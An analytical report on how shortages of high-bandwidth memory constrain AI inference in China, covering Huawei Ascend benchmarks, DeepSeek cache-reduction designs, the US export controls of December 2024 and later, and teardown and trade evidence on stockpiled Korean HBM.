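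These results weaken the first link of the chain for large batches. Halving the 910C's bandwidth, with nothing else changed, would add about 19 ms to the 84 ms step, or 22%, whereas the simple formula predicts that the step would take twice as long. At the 15 ms limit, the same loss of bandwidth would add about 11 ms to a 25 ms step, or 43%. Slower memory therefore hurts a service that must answer quickly more than one designed to serve as many users as possible at once.

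Gu and colleagues found clearer signs of a bandwidth limit. They varied the number of cores running decode and measured how much of the memory bandwidth the cores used. Bandwidth use rose at first but soon levelled off, and further cores added little throughput. This test measures work within a chip, while the totals for DeepSeek-R1 also include time spent exchanging data between chips.

With a single user, memory bandwidth matters most. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares a server of eight Nvidia H20s, a restricted chip that is still widely deployed, with published results for the B300. In the number formats each chip used, the B300 had about 46 times the arithmetic speed of the H20 but only 1.67 times the bandwidth. It generated 384 tokens per second against the H20's 271, or 1.42 times as many. The software differed, so the ratio isn't exact, but the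 B300's extra arithmetic speed clearly made little difference.

Measurements on the older Ascend 910B support the same conclusion. According to *A-IO* (2026), generating 512 tokens with a model of 7 billion weights moved about 7.1 TB through HBM, or 14 GB per token, which is the size of the whole model. Using a model with 1 billion weights for the same task reduced the traffic to 1.0 TB, although the smaller model is weaker.

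### Spreading experts over many chips

Zuo and colleagues used 320 dies in their test's decode group so that each die would hold just one expert per layer. Those experts take up about 2.6 GB per die. With only 32 dies, each would have to hold at least eight experts per layer, or about 20 GB, and read nearly all of them in every step. Spreading the experts over more dies therefore leaves more memory for caches and shortens each step.

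But every die must also hold its own copy of the weights that all tokens use, about 13 GB. The 320 copies take up 4.3 TB, more than six times the size of the model and about a fifth of the group's memory. The layout saves bandwidth but uses more total capacity, and an operator needs at least 160 chips with 1,280 stacks of HBM to run it. A fault also affects more users, since one failed die can leave the rest of its group idle.

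Delay on Huawei's network grows much more slowly than the number of dies. Sending a batch of tokens to their experts took 116 microseconds among 8 dies and 152 among 256, compared with 194 among 256 Nvidia H800s. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds on Huawei's system and 360 on Nvidia's. The fast network helps Huawei make up for its weaker chips.

LMSYS measured the trade-off with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the H20. Increasing the group from 16 to 32 chips raised the number of million-token conversations each chip could hold from two to four. But with 16 or 32 short conversations per chip, the smaller group generated between 3.6% and 20% more tokens per chip, because more of the traffic stayed inside each server.

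### What a vendor's benchmark leaves out

Huawei's tests used favourable conditions. Real conversations start and end at different times, but in the cloud division's peak test, all prompts had the same length, the software forced every answer to run to a fixed length, and decode started only after prefill had finished for every conversation.

The results also depend on how often the model correctly guesses upcoming tokens. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of guesses would be correct, while the cloud division reported about 90%. If only half were correct, the 84 ms step would yield about 1,700 tokens per second instead of 1,943, and each token would take 56 ms, exceeding the system's limit.

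Which chip ranks higher also depends on the measure. Zuo and colleagues divide decode throughput by rated arithmetic speed, which puts the 910C ahead of the H800 by 1.29 to 1.17. Dividing by memory bandwidth puts the H800 ahead, with about 690 tokens per second for each TB/s compared with about 610 for the 910C. Neither measure accounts for price, electricity or the number of chips a buyer can get.

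Huawei's cloud division also describes a more realistic workload on 128 chips, with prompts averaging 13,000 tokens and answers averaging 2,100. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and 35 ms for each one after that. But the report gives no throughput for this workload, so we can't tell how many users each chip served.

Yu (2026), an outside operator, had a harder time. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* describes running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a version that reads images on 16 Ascend 910 devices with 64 GB each. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's version of the serving program vLLM. For the image version, Yu also had to keep two features meant to raise throughput turned off because they produced errors. Speculative decoding was the least stable feature, and under sustained load the devices sometimes failed and needed a restart. Once running,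 the image version matched or exceeded its reference scores, so the faults reduced speed and reliability but not accuracy.

Memory was also tighter than the model's design implies, because a software stack that can't use a model's smallest format needs more HBM. DeepSeek stores the experts of V4-Flash as 4-bit numbers, which brings its 284 billion parameters to roughly 160 GB. Yu's 8-bit version took up about 300 GB. The image version, stored at 16 bits, took up 540 GB and filled 36 of the 59 GB available on each device before any conversation began.

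Yu's study covers one team and one early software version. Problems of this kind can disappear quickly, as Shan and colleagues observed on AMD's MI355X chip. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, the chip produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. Within 26 days, AMD engineers had raised throughput more than a hundredfold, mostly by replacing generic code with code written for the chip. Early results on any new chip, including an Ascend, are therefore weak evidence of its eventual speed.

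### Designing models with a smaller cache

The largest savings have come from changes to attention itself. From DeepSeek-V1 to V4.1-Flash, the cache that each token adds has shrunk about 437-fold.

| Model | Cache per token |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | about 390 KB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 70 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes |

The V3.2 figure comes from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), and the others follow from the ratios in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The figures for V4 and V4.1 exclude the small cache of recent tokens.

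Latent attention, which DeepSeek used through V3.2, compresses keys and values together. This reduces the memory a conversation occupies and the data the chip reads for each token.

V3.2 added sparse attention, the selective reading that V4.1-Flash also uses. By itself, this saves bandwidth but not memory capacity. The system can't discard the unread entries because the next token may need them, and the index keys take up some extra memory.

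V4 saves both by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 21 layers of V4-Flash select the 512 most relevant entries, while 20 others read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens. The first group merges every four tokens into one entry. V4.1 saves more by sharing entries between layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers.

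V4 and V4.1 also drop older entries from their detailed cache of recent tokens. Serving programs can do the same with other models' caches, but those models were not trained to work without the dropped entries. DeepSeek trains V4 and V4.1 with the limited window from the start, so they learn to rely on the compressed cache for anything older.

It is hard to tell how much these designs reduce quality. DeepSeek reports that the 4-bit cache caused only marginal losses, and that V4.1-Flash before fine-tuning roughly matches V4-Pro, which has three times as many parameters. But V4.1-Flash also had better training data, which could hide a loss from the smaller cache. After fine-tuning, it still trails much larger models on scientific tasks for agents, perhaps because it is smaller. A clean test would require training two models that differ only in their attention.

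Operators can't add most of these designs to an existing model, because the model must be trained to use them, but they can store the same model more compactly. LMSYS kept V4-Pro's experts in 4-bit form on H20s and converted them during use, since H20s can't calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. In the 32-chip layout, this left room for 1.7 times as many cached tokens. A more compact way of tracking partly compressed entries raised that to 3.9 times the original number. DeepSeek itself released V4-Pro with 4-bit weights, so it supports the smaller format.

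The extra room increased output. The final system generated 67 tokens per second with one conversation of a million tokens per chip, and 177 with four, which the earlier versions couldn't hold. This is direct evidence from hardware that memory capacity can limit throughput, at least for very long conversations.

Converting 4-bit weights takes time, however, so shrinking the weights doesn't raise speed in proportion when the chip has to do this extra work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on AMD's older MI250, which also lacks 4-bit arithmetic. Unpacking weights, sorting tokens by expert, waiting between layers and working with small batches together limited speed there, rather than HBM bandwidth alone.

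### Reusing caches and moving them out of HBM

Many requests begin with text the system has already processed, such as standing instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. The operator can store the cache for that text and load it instead of repeating prefill. DeepSeek has reported that it finds the cache for more than 56% of input tokens in such a store.

Zuo and colleagues tested CloudMatrix384 with caches kept in the ordinary memory attached to the servers' central processors. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, reusing cached results for 90% of the tokens raised prefill throughput 2.28-fold and cut the wait for the first token by 59%. Loading caches over the ordinary data-centre network instead of Huawei's fast one made prefill up to a third slower.

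Cache reuse saves arithmetic in prefill but doesn't reduce what decode reads, because the chip still needs the whole cache to continue the conversation. It can still save HBM indirectly by making prefill chips available for decode. In the 256-chip test, 96 chips handled prefill, each with 128 GB of HBM. At 90% reuse, about 42 chips could do the same work, freeing the other 54.

Huawei's Unified Cache Manager, announced in August 2025, spreads stored caches across HBM, ordinary memory and solid-state drives according to how soon the system is likely to need them. Moving an idle conversation's cache to a drive frees HBM capacity but doesn't reduce the bandwidth that active conversations use.

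DeepSeek has also reduced what it stores by not saving V4.1-Flash's detailed cache of recent tokens to drives. When a user returns, the system rebuilds an approximation of that cache by reprocessing the last 128 tokens, whereas an exact reconstruction would require 5,120. DeepSeek reports a negligible loss of quality, and the stored cache is about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's. This reduces the load on drives and ordinary memory, while the savings in HBM come from the changes to attention.

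Sparse attention may let operators move the caches of active conversations out of HBM. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) tests this with DeepSeek-V4. For 32 conversations of about 64,000 tokens, 0.5 GB of cache stays permanently in the AI chip's memory and 14.1 GB is kept in ordinary memory.

Moving all 14.1 GB to the chip for every token would take about 220 milliseconds over a typical connection of 64 GB per second. Moving only the entries the model selects, about 0.35 GB, would take 5 or 6 milliseconds. But the model selects them by scanning a 2.8 GB index, and sending that index for every token would add another 44 milliseconds. The method is therefore practical only if the index stays in HBM or the central processor scans it. Even then, the extra milliseconds matter more to a service with a 15 ms limit than to one with a 50 ms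 limit.

High-bandwidth flash would replace some HBM with stacked flash, the memory used in solid-state drives. Flash holds far more data than DRAM in the same space, and reading many parts of a stack in parallel could provide high bandwidth. But each read takes longer to start, and repeated writing wears flash out, so it would suit weights, which an operator writes once and reads constantly, better than a cache that grows with every token. It would also need much of the stacking and packaging that makes HBM difficult to produce.

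*MemExplorer* (2026), a design study, estimates how such memories would perform by modeling chips with different combinations of HBM, stacked on-chip memory and other types within a fixed power budget. It assumes that decode always uses the largest batch that fits in memory. The tests of DeepSeek-R1 show that a latency limit can force an operator to use a much smaller batch, so simulated gains from extra capacity may not appear in a real service.

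The methods differ in what they save and in how well tests support them.

| Method | Saves HBM capacity | Saves HBM bandwidth in decode | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing, merging or sharing cache entries | yes | yes | released models |
| Reading only selected entries | no | yes | released models |
| Storing weights or caches at 4 bits | yes | yes, with some extra work | released models, tests on H20s |
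| Reusing stored prompts | indirectly, through fewer prefill chips | no | tests on 910Cs |
| Moving idle caches to memory or drives | yes | no | systems in use |
| Moving active caches to ordinary memory | yes | yes, but with added delay | experimental system |
| High-bandwidth flash | possibly | uncertain | design proposals |

### Whether efficiency removes the limit

These savings suggest that better software and model design could overcome China's shortage of HBM. V4.1-Flash uses 1/79 as much cache per token as V3.2. LMSYS raised the output of its H20s on short conversations from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip without changing the hardware. If such gains continue, Chinese companies could serve many more users from the same number of HBM stacks.

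One reply is that an efficient Chinese model doesn't by itself close the gap with companies that have more and better chips, because they get the same savings. DeepSeek publishes its models and methods, and Shan and colleagues found that V4-Pro ran well on Nvidia chips on the day of its release, although DeepSeek had designed it partly for Ascend. Between that day and 5 June 2026, software improvements raised the output of Nvidia's B200 from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, at 50 tokens per second for each user.

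This matters for competition between China and the United States, but less for whether HBM limits inference in China. If a change halves the memory needed for each user, a Chinese operator can serve more people, whether or not American operators can do the same. Chinese companies that use Nvidia chips also benefit, as the H20 tests show.

Another reply is that longer conversations and agents will use up the savings. DeepSeek's engineers write that agents have made workloads more input-heavy and that large caches still strain HBM and drives. Lower costs may also lead people to use models more.

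DeepSeek-R1 uses about 0.9 GB of cache for a conversation of 13,000 tokens, the average prompt length in Huawei's production example. In V4.1-Flash, the same amount of memory holds a million tokens. Longer conversations alone would therefore bring cache use back to the R1 level only if the average length grew almost eightyfold. Agents also read much more text than they write, which increases prefill, and prefill depends mainly on arithmetic.

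Growth in the number of users and agents is a more serious problem for the argument, because it has no such limit. Each active conversation needs a share of the decode chips' time, however small its cache. A smaller cache also doesn't reduce the weights that a busy service has to read in every step. Hardware tests of how many tokens a chip can generate can't show how much demand will grow.

Better software increases the number of tokens each chip generates, but not the number of chips Huawei can build from a given supply of HBM. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, even if the finished chip spends more time waiting for the network than reading memory. Software would ease the HBM shortage in chip production only if it let Huawei sell useful chips with fewer stacks or cheaper memory.

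## What the law says: the US controls of December 2024

Most of Huawei's HBM came from South Korea, and until the end of 2024 US law did little to stop that. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had restricted sales of AI processors and advanced chipmaking machines to China in 2022 and 2023, but had set no country-wide limit on memory. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, set that limit. It restricts sales of HBM to Chinese companies and sales of machines for making it in China.

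### Which memory the rule covers

The US government keeps a coded list of goods that need an export licence. The new entry, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s/mm²):

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in mm²

If the maker sells the stack inside a package of its own, the bandwidth and area of the package count instead.

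Micron gives a bandwidth of 410 GB/s for its HBM2E stack. *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, notes that the exact stack areas aren't known and assumes 100 to 125 mm² and a maximum bandwidth of 461 GB/s for HBM2E. The table applies both ends of that area range to HBM2E and to an HBM3 stack at 819 GB/s.

| Stack | Bandwidth | Density at 100 mm² | Density at 125 mm² |
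|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E, Micron's figure | 410 GB/s | 4.10 | 3.28 |
| HBM2E, top speed | 461 GB/s | 4.61 | 3.69 |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 8.19 | 6.55 |

All of these are well above the threshold of 2. Micron's HBM2E stack would have to cover more than 205 mm² to fall below it. The Next Platform puts HBM2, the generation CXMT was making in early 2026, at about 3.1. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production when the controls were issued exceeded the threshold. Ordinary memory falls far below it. A GDDR6 chip, used in graphics cards, delivers 64 GB/s by Micron's figures, so it would need a licence only if it were smaller than 32 mm².

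BIS chose bandwidth density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let chip designers use a larger number of smaller stacks at little extra cost. The entry also covers memory that departs from JEDEC's standard, including custom designs.

Sellers need a licence to ship such memory to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, and to ship it anywhere to a company headquartered in one of them. The rule therefore covers sales to a Huawei subsidiary in Vietnam, for example. BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications for Chinese companies and a presumption of approval to those for foreign companies that operate in China.

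### How US law reaches South Korean memory

Samsung and SK Hynix make HBM outside the United States, so a control on American exports wouldn't affect them. BIS therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. BIS brought HBM under the advanced computing version of this rule by creating the new entry.

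*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that this version covers Samsung and SK Hynix because both use American equipment to make all their chips. In the December rule, BIS also tells exporters to presume that any chip in the world came from a factory with at least one relevant US tool. The US government can't easily punish a Chinese company inside China for breaking these rules, but a company in an allied country faces serious legal and financial risks. CSIS therefore expects the rules to work mainly by changing what American and allied firms are willing to sell.

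### The exception for older memory

License Exception HBM lets companies from the United States and certain allied countries ship HBM stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s/mm² without applying for a licence. The designer of the final chip must buy the stacks without going through a distributor, and the seller must ship them directly to the plant that will package them with a processor.

If that plant belongs to a company from the United States or an allied country, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the stacks inside. If more than 1% are missing, the seller must find out why before shipping the chips onward, and report to BIS if it can't explain the shortfall.

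The finished chip must also stay below the performance limits for AI processors. US law measures a processor by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled. The Ascend 910C does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 12,800, and the 910B's is about half that. Huawei therefore can't use the exception to buy even old HBM for these chips.

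The rule's licence requirement begins at 2 GB/s per mm², and 3.3 is the upper limit of an exception. CSIS and The Next Platform both present 3.3 as the point where the ban begins. HBM2, at about 3.1, needs a licence unless the sale meets the exception's conditions, and US officials told CSIS that they meant to keep allowing such sales under strict checks. HBM2E is mostly too fast to qualify, although a 410 GB/s stack of 125 mm² would fall just below the limit.

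A temporary general licence also allows some HBM to reach any country, including China, inside products that are not themselves controlled, such as certain consumer electronics. BIS set the licence to expire on 31 December 2026.

### Memory inside a finished chip

The new entry covers loose stacks. Once a packaging firm has joined HBM to a processor, the package counts as a processor if processing is its main function. Two older entries, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, then determine whether it needs a licence. The base die under a stack doesn't count as a processor for this purpose, so it doesn't exempt the stack.

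In the December rule, the two older entries covered chips based on their processing performance, regardless of memory. A chip with a TPP below 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's, fell outside both however much HBM it carried. BIS considered the existing controls on finished chips sufficient, but a seller could attach HBM to a very weak processor and ship the package, and the buyer could then remove the memory. Grunewald and Akula report that several Taiwanese firms helped Chinese buyers do this. Such sales may have been illegal anyway, because the package's main function was arguably to carry memory.

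Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of how well a chip generates text, as LMSYS's single-user test of the H20 showed. A chip designed to stay below a limit on arithmetic speed can therefore still be useful for decode if it has fast memory.

### The dates, and what the text leaves open

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers didn't have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. Shipments already on their way on 6 January 2025 could still be completed until 3 February. Chinese companies used the four weeks after BIS announced the controls to buy HBM.

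The rule sets out what sellers may not do and records what BIS believed, including that Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM. It doesn't show how many stacks entered China before or after the deadline, or whether BIS has granted licences despite its presumption of denial. The rule is therefore good evidence that the ordinary legal supply of HBM ended, but weak evidence that all supply did.

### Tools for making HBM in China

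BIS also tried to stop Chinese factories from replacing the imports. The rule requires a licence to sell China a machine designed for etching the holes for through-silicon vias if it meets three conditions:

- it removes silicon at more than 7 micrometres per minute
- the depth of the holes varies by no more than 2% across the wafer
- it can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

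This entry does not cover a machine that fails even one of the three criteria, because BIS wanted to keep equipment for older kinds of chip available. Another entry covers machines that etch the back of a wafer to expose the buried ends of the vias, if the machines can correct for uneven grinding and detect when to stop.

The same country-wide list includes no machines designed to fill the holes with metal or to bond dies to each other. Grunewald and Akula are most concerned about hybrid bonding, which makes stacks thinner and which they expect future generations of HBM to need. They also propose controls on plasma dicing, which separates dies by etching instead of sawing, and on tools that measure how well stacked dies line up.

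Selling these tools to a Chinese memory maker may still require a licence. A separate control requires one for almost any item under US jurisdiction if the seller knows the item will go to a facility making "advanced-node" chips. BIS rewrote the definition of such chips to include HBM.

Under the old definition, DRAM was advanced if it had a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated lines in the circuit. Manufacturers could store more data in the same area by using more compact cells or stacking dies, while keeping the half-pitch above 18 nanometres. Under the new definition, DRAM is advanced if a memory cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

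A stack's density is its total capacity divided by its footprint. Patel and colleagues put a single SK Hynix HBM3 die at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below the limit. Two stacked dies would exceed it, and eight would reach 1.28, more than four times the limit. BIS states the limit in gigabits but tells exporters to measure capacity in gigabytes, which makes the calculation confusing. An exporter who didn't convert the units would get 0.16 for the eight-die stack and might conclude that it was exempt.

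A plant that makes the dies but leaves the stacking to another company is harder to classify, because its own product may be below the density limit. Its status would then depend on the size of its memory cells. BIS tells exporters to treat physically connected buildings as a single facility unless they can show otherwise, but this doesn't settle the question when the stacking happens in another city.

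### The Entity List and CXMT

On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that US companies can't supply without a licence. BIS's *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024), a set of briefing slides, lists 16 organisations under a stricter regime called Footnote 5. US law also covers foreign-made chipmaking tools supplied to these organisations if the tools contain even one chip produced with US technology. Almost every modern tool contains such a chip, so the rule could conceivably reach every toolmaker in the world, according to CSIS.

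BIS largely exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments can impose their own controls. South Korea isn't one of the 33, so the US rule applies to its toolmakers even when they ship from within the country.

CXMT was not among the 140. Grunewald and Akula attribute its absence to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. They add that BIS was reportedly considering CXMT for the list in May 2025, but seems to have shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons.

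CXMT is still subject to the country-wide controls, and a US company can't knowingly equip one of CXMT's factories to make advanced DRAM. But while a customer's presence on the Entity List is enough to require a licence, a company selling to CXMT has to judge what a particular factory will make with a tool. This gives both buyer and seller more room for error and deception.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military, under Section 1260H of a defence law. It added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). TechNews' *美更新中國軍工企業清單！長鑫、長江、中際旭創入列* (2026) reports that SMIC and the flash-memory maker YMTC are also on the list. According to Grunewald and Akula, the listing only bars the Pentagon from doing business with CXMT.

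The listing still hurts CXMT's reputation while the company is trying to use a global memory shortage to expand abroad (Sherri Wang, *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*, 2026). CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August 2026. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), says the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to label a company as linked to the military. He also sees signs in recent cases that judges are prepared to examine the government's evidence. A victory would remove the label but wouldn't give CXMT access to any tool that the export rules forbid.

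### Changes up to December 2026

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease its memory controls as part of a trade deal. But HBM still had its own entry on the control list in November 2026, when BIS issued another rule on advanced computing.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule deals mainly with data centres abroad. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The requirement doesn't apply to HBM sold separately from chips. It could still reduce the memory available for Chinese inference, because a company that rents chips abroad uses their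 HBM without importing it.

The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

A trade truce with China also led BIS to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025. The rule, which BIS had published that September, would extend Entity List restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by listed ones. Without it, a listed company can keep buying controlled technology through a subsidiary that isn't on the list.

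That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027, so the Affiliates Rule is still suspended. Even if the rule took effect, it wouldn't cover CXMT unless BIS listed the company or one of its major owners.

### Whether to tighten the controls

Grunewald and Akula argued in February 2026 that the United States should close the remaining gaps in the controls. They want BIS to put CXMT on the Entity List, control hybrid bonding, and give much less notice of new rules so that Chinese companies can't stockpile. They also want the Netherlands to end the sales of older lithography machines to China that it still allows. Chinese factories can use these machines to make more advanced dies by printing each layer in several steps, although this takes longer and causes more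 defects.

Their general principle is that controls should be based on what China can make in large quantities, since a product that lags the world's best may still relieve a shortage in China. They also see memory controls as a complement to selling Nvidia's H200 to China. If the purpose of selling American chips to China is to weaken demand for Huawei's, letting Huawei have more HBM would work against that purpose.

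One objection to the controls is that they speed up China's switch to domestic HBM. Ray Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* (December 2024) argued that CXMT had fallen behind in HBM more because of low investment than because of export controls. CXMT had probably seen too small a market for HBM. Once Chinese chip designers can't buy from Samsung, they have a strong reason to buy from CXMT and help it improve, and the government has a strong reason to fund the work.

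This is plausible, but Wang still expected the controls to make Chinese progress slower and more expensive, partly because HBM production needs many of the tools that the United States also restricts. The incentive to replace imports would also be hard to remove now, because even if BIS lifted the ban, Chinese companies would know that it could return.

The controls also cost allied firms money. Wang estimated that Samsung earned 20% of its HBM revenue in China in 2024. He also reported that Chinese AI chips accounted for only about 1% of the world's HBM consumption that year, which seems hard to reconcile with Samsung's 20%. Stockpiling may explain part of the difference, since stockpiled memory hasn't yet been used in a chip. Samsung loses less if it can sell the same stacks elsewhere, and The Next Platform expected the ban to leave more HBM for buyers outside China.

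Japanese toolmakers have more to lose from stricter rules. BIS exempts exports from Japan, so adding CXMT to the Entity List would mainly stop American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, unless Japan imposed a similar restriction. Without one, Tokyo Electron could win some of their business. To address this, Grunewald and Akula suggest that the United States persuade Japan to change its law, help Tokyo Electron find other customers or, as a last resort, withdraw the exemption.

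Weak enforcement could undermine any of these measures. CSIS says BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends heavily on companies to check their own customers. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American suppliers. BIS already struggles to enforce its existing rules, and more rules would add to its work.

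Grunewald and Akula want to strengthen BIS for this reason. They support a 60% budget increase, to $303 million, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in April 2025 that would reward people who report violations. Some of their other proposals would be easier to enforce than the current rules. For example, if CXMT were added to the Entity List, sellers would not have to judge what each of its factories makes.

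New limits on equipment sales would probably have little effect on Chinese HBM output at first. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that CXMT has already bought enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. A ban on servicing could have an effect sooner, because lithography machines already in Chinese factories need maintenance. The Dutch government would have to agree to any such ban on machines made by ASML.

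## What teardowns and trade records show: the stock of Samsung and SK Hynix memory

Huawei shipped more Ascend chips in 2025 than in 2024, although legal imports of HBM had ended and Chinese makers produced very little. It must have used memory already in China or memory obtained by getting around the controls. Teardowns can identify who made that memory, and sales figures and trade statistics give a rough idea of how much there was.

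### Inside the Ascend 910C

TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, announced in August that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the findings in October. The processor dies came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The memory was HBM2E, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another.

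In November 2026, both memory makers told reporters investigating smuggling that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it hadn't supplied Huawei since 2020 (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). The teardowns don't contradict these statements, because a stack can reveal its maker, but Huawei could have bought it from a distributor or another Chinese company. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) allege that Samsung's Chinese customers passed HBM on to Huawei.

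The teardowns also can't show whether the memory entered China before or after the controls, because HBM2E was legal to sell to most Chinese companies in 2024 and is the type that smugglers allegedly supplied in 2025.

A few samples prove that some 910Cs contain Korean memory, but they are weak evidence of what proportion do. If 60% of all 910Cs had Chinese memory, TechInsights would still find foreign memory in all three chips it picked at random about 6% of the time. Finding it in ten such chips would be much stronger evidence, but would still be compatible with a Chinese share of about a quarter. Chips that reach a foreign laboratory are also unlikely to be a random sample. CXMT was still making the slower HBM2 in early 2026, so Huawei had almost nowhere to get HBM2E except from Korean manufacturers. This is a better reason to think that most 910Cs use Korean memory.

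Huawei's stock of foreign processors was also limited. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an earlier SemiAnalysis article, that TSMC made 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Each 910C takes two, so these dies could make at most 1.45 million chips, slightly fewer than the 1.6 million they think the memory stock could equip. The teardowns show that Huawei depended on foreign suppliers for both processors and memory, but not which would run out first.

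No public teardown of Huawei's 2026 chips appears to identify the maker of their memory. Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without a named source. Taking apart several 950DTs could help settle whether the memory Huawei sells as HiZQ 2.0 contains Chinese or Korean dies.

### How many stacks China bought

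The usual figure for the stock is 13 million stacks. Patel, Nishball and Xie published it in April 2025 as the amount Huawei had accumulated before the ban. In September, Patel and colleagues gave the same total for China as a whole. They wrote that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date, and that the rest came through other suppliers and methods of shipment.

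| Part of the total | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Samsung, in the last month | 7.0 million |
| Samsung, earlier | 4.4 million |
| Other suppliers and methods of shipment | 1.6 million |
| Total | 13.0 million |

The lower two parts add up to 6 million, which is why the stock also appears as 6 million stacks plus 7 million in the last month. This version assumes that only Samsung sold HBM to China that month.

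The published counts all depend on one research firm's estimate, so they don't corroborate one another. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) credits the 13 million figure to SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI starts its own calculation from the same number. Samsung refused to confirm anything about its clients.

The totals in the two SemiAnalysis articles may also cover different things. The April total covers memory that arrived before the ban. The September total includes other "methods of shipment", which might mean memory that arrived later inside other products. If so, adding smuggled memory to the 13 million would count some stacks twice.

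There is better evidence that Chinese companies were stockpiling. Reuters' *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024), published in August, four months before the controls, cited three people familiar with the matter who said that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more HBM since early that year. Most of the demand was for HBM2E. One of the three said that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, and one said that Huawei used Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chip, which matches what TechInsights later found.

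Samsung was the main supplier partly because, according to Reuters, Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023 and SK Hynix was concentrating on more advanced memory for American customers. Reuters's sources didn't give a number of stacks, and Reuters described the volume as hard to estimate. The buyers included satellite manufacturers and Tencent, so Huawei didn't get all of the memory.

### Checking the count against Samsung's sales

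An estimate of Samsung's total output offers a partial check on the 7 million stacks. Chiang and Strom, in *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025*, report that industry observers put Samsung's HBM supply in the fourth quarter of 2024 at just over 2 billion gigabytes. The unit is almost certainly wrong. That much memory would fill 125 million stacks of 16 GB, but the 4.5 million chips Nvidia sold in all of 2025 would need only 36 million stacks at eight per chip. If the observers meant gigabits, Samsung supplied the equivalent of about 15.6 million 16 GB stacks that quarter.

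On that reading, Samsung would have sold 7 million stacks, or 45% of a quarter's supply, in one month. Its average monthly production would have been only about 5.2 million. Samsung could have made the sale by drawing on inventory or postponing other deliveries, but the sale would have been a very large part of its business.

Samsung reported a jump in HBM sales in the fourth quarter, to 1.9 times those of the third according to TrendForce's *Samsung to Supply Enhanced HBM3E by Q1 End* (2025). If volume rose in proportion, the increase was equivalent to about 7.4 million stacks, which is close to SemiAnalysis's figure for the last month. The match may be a coincidence, because Samsung said it had expanded supplies of HBM3E to makers of graphics processors and to data-centre customers, which would also have raised its sales.

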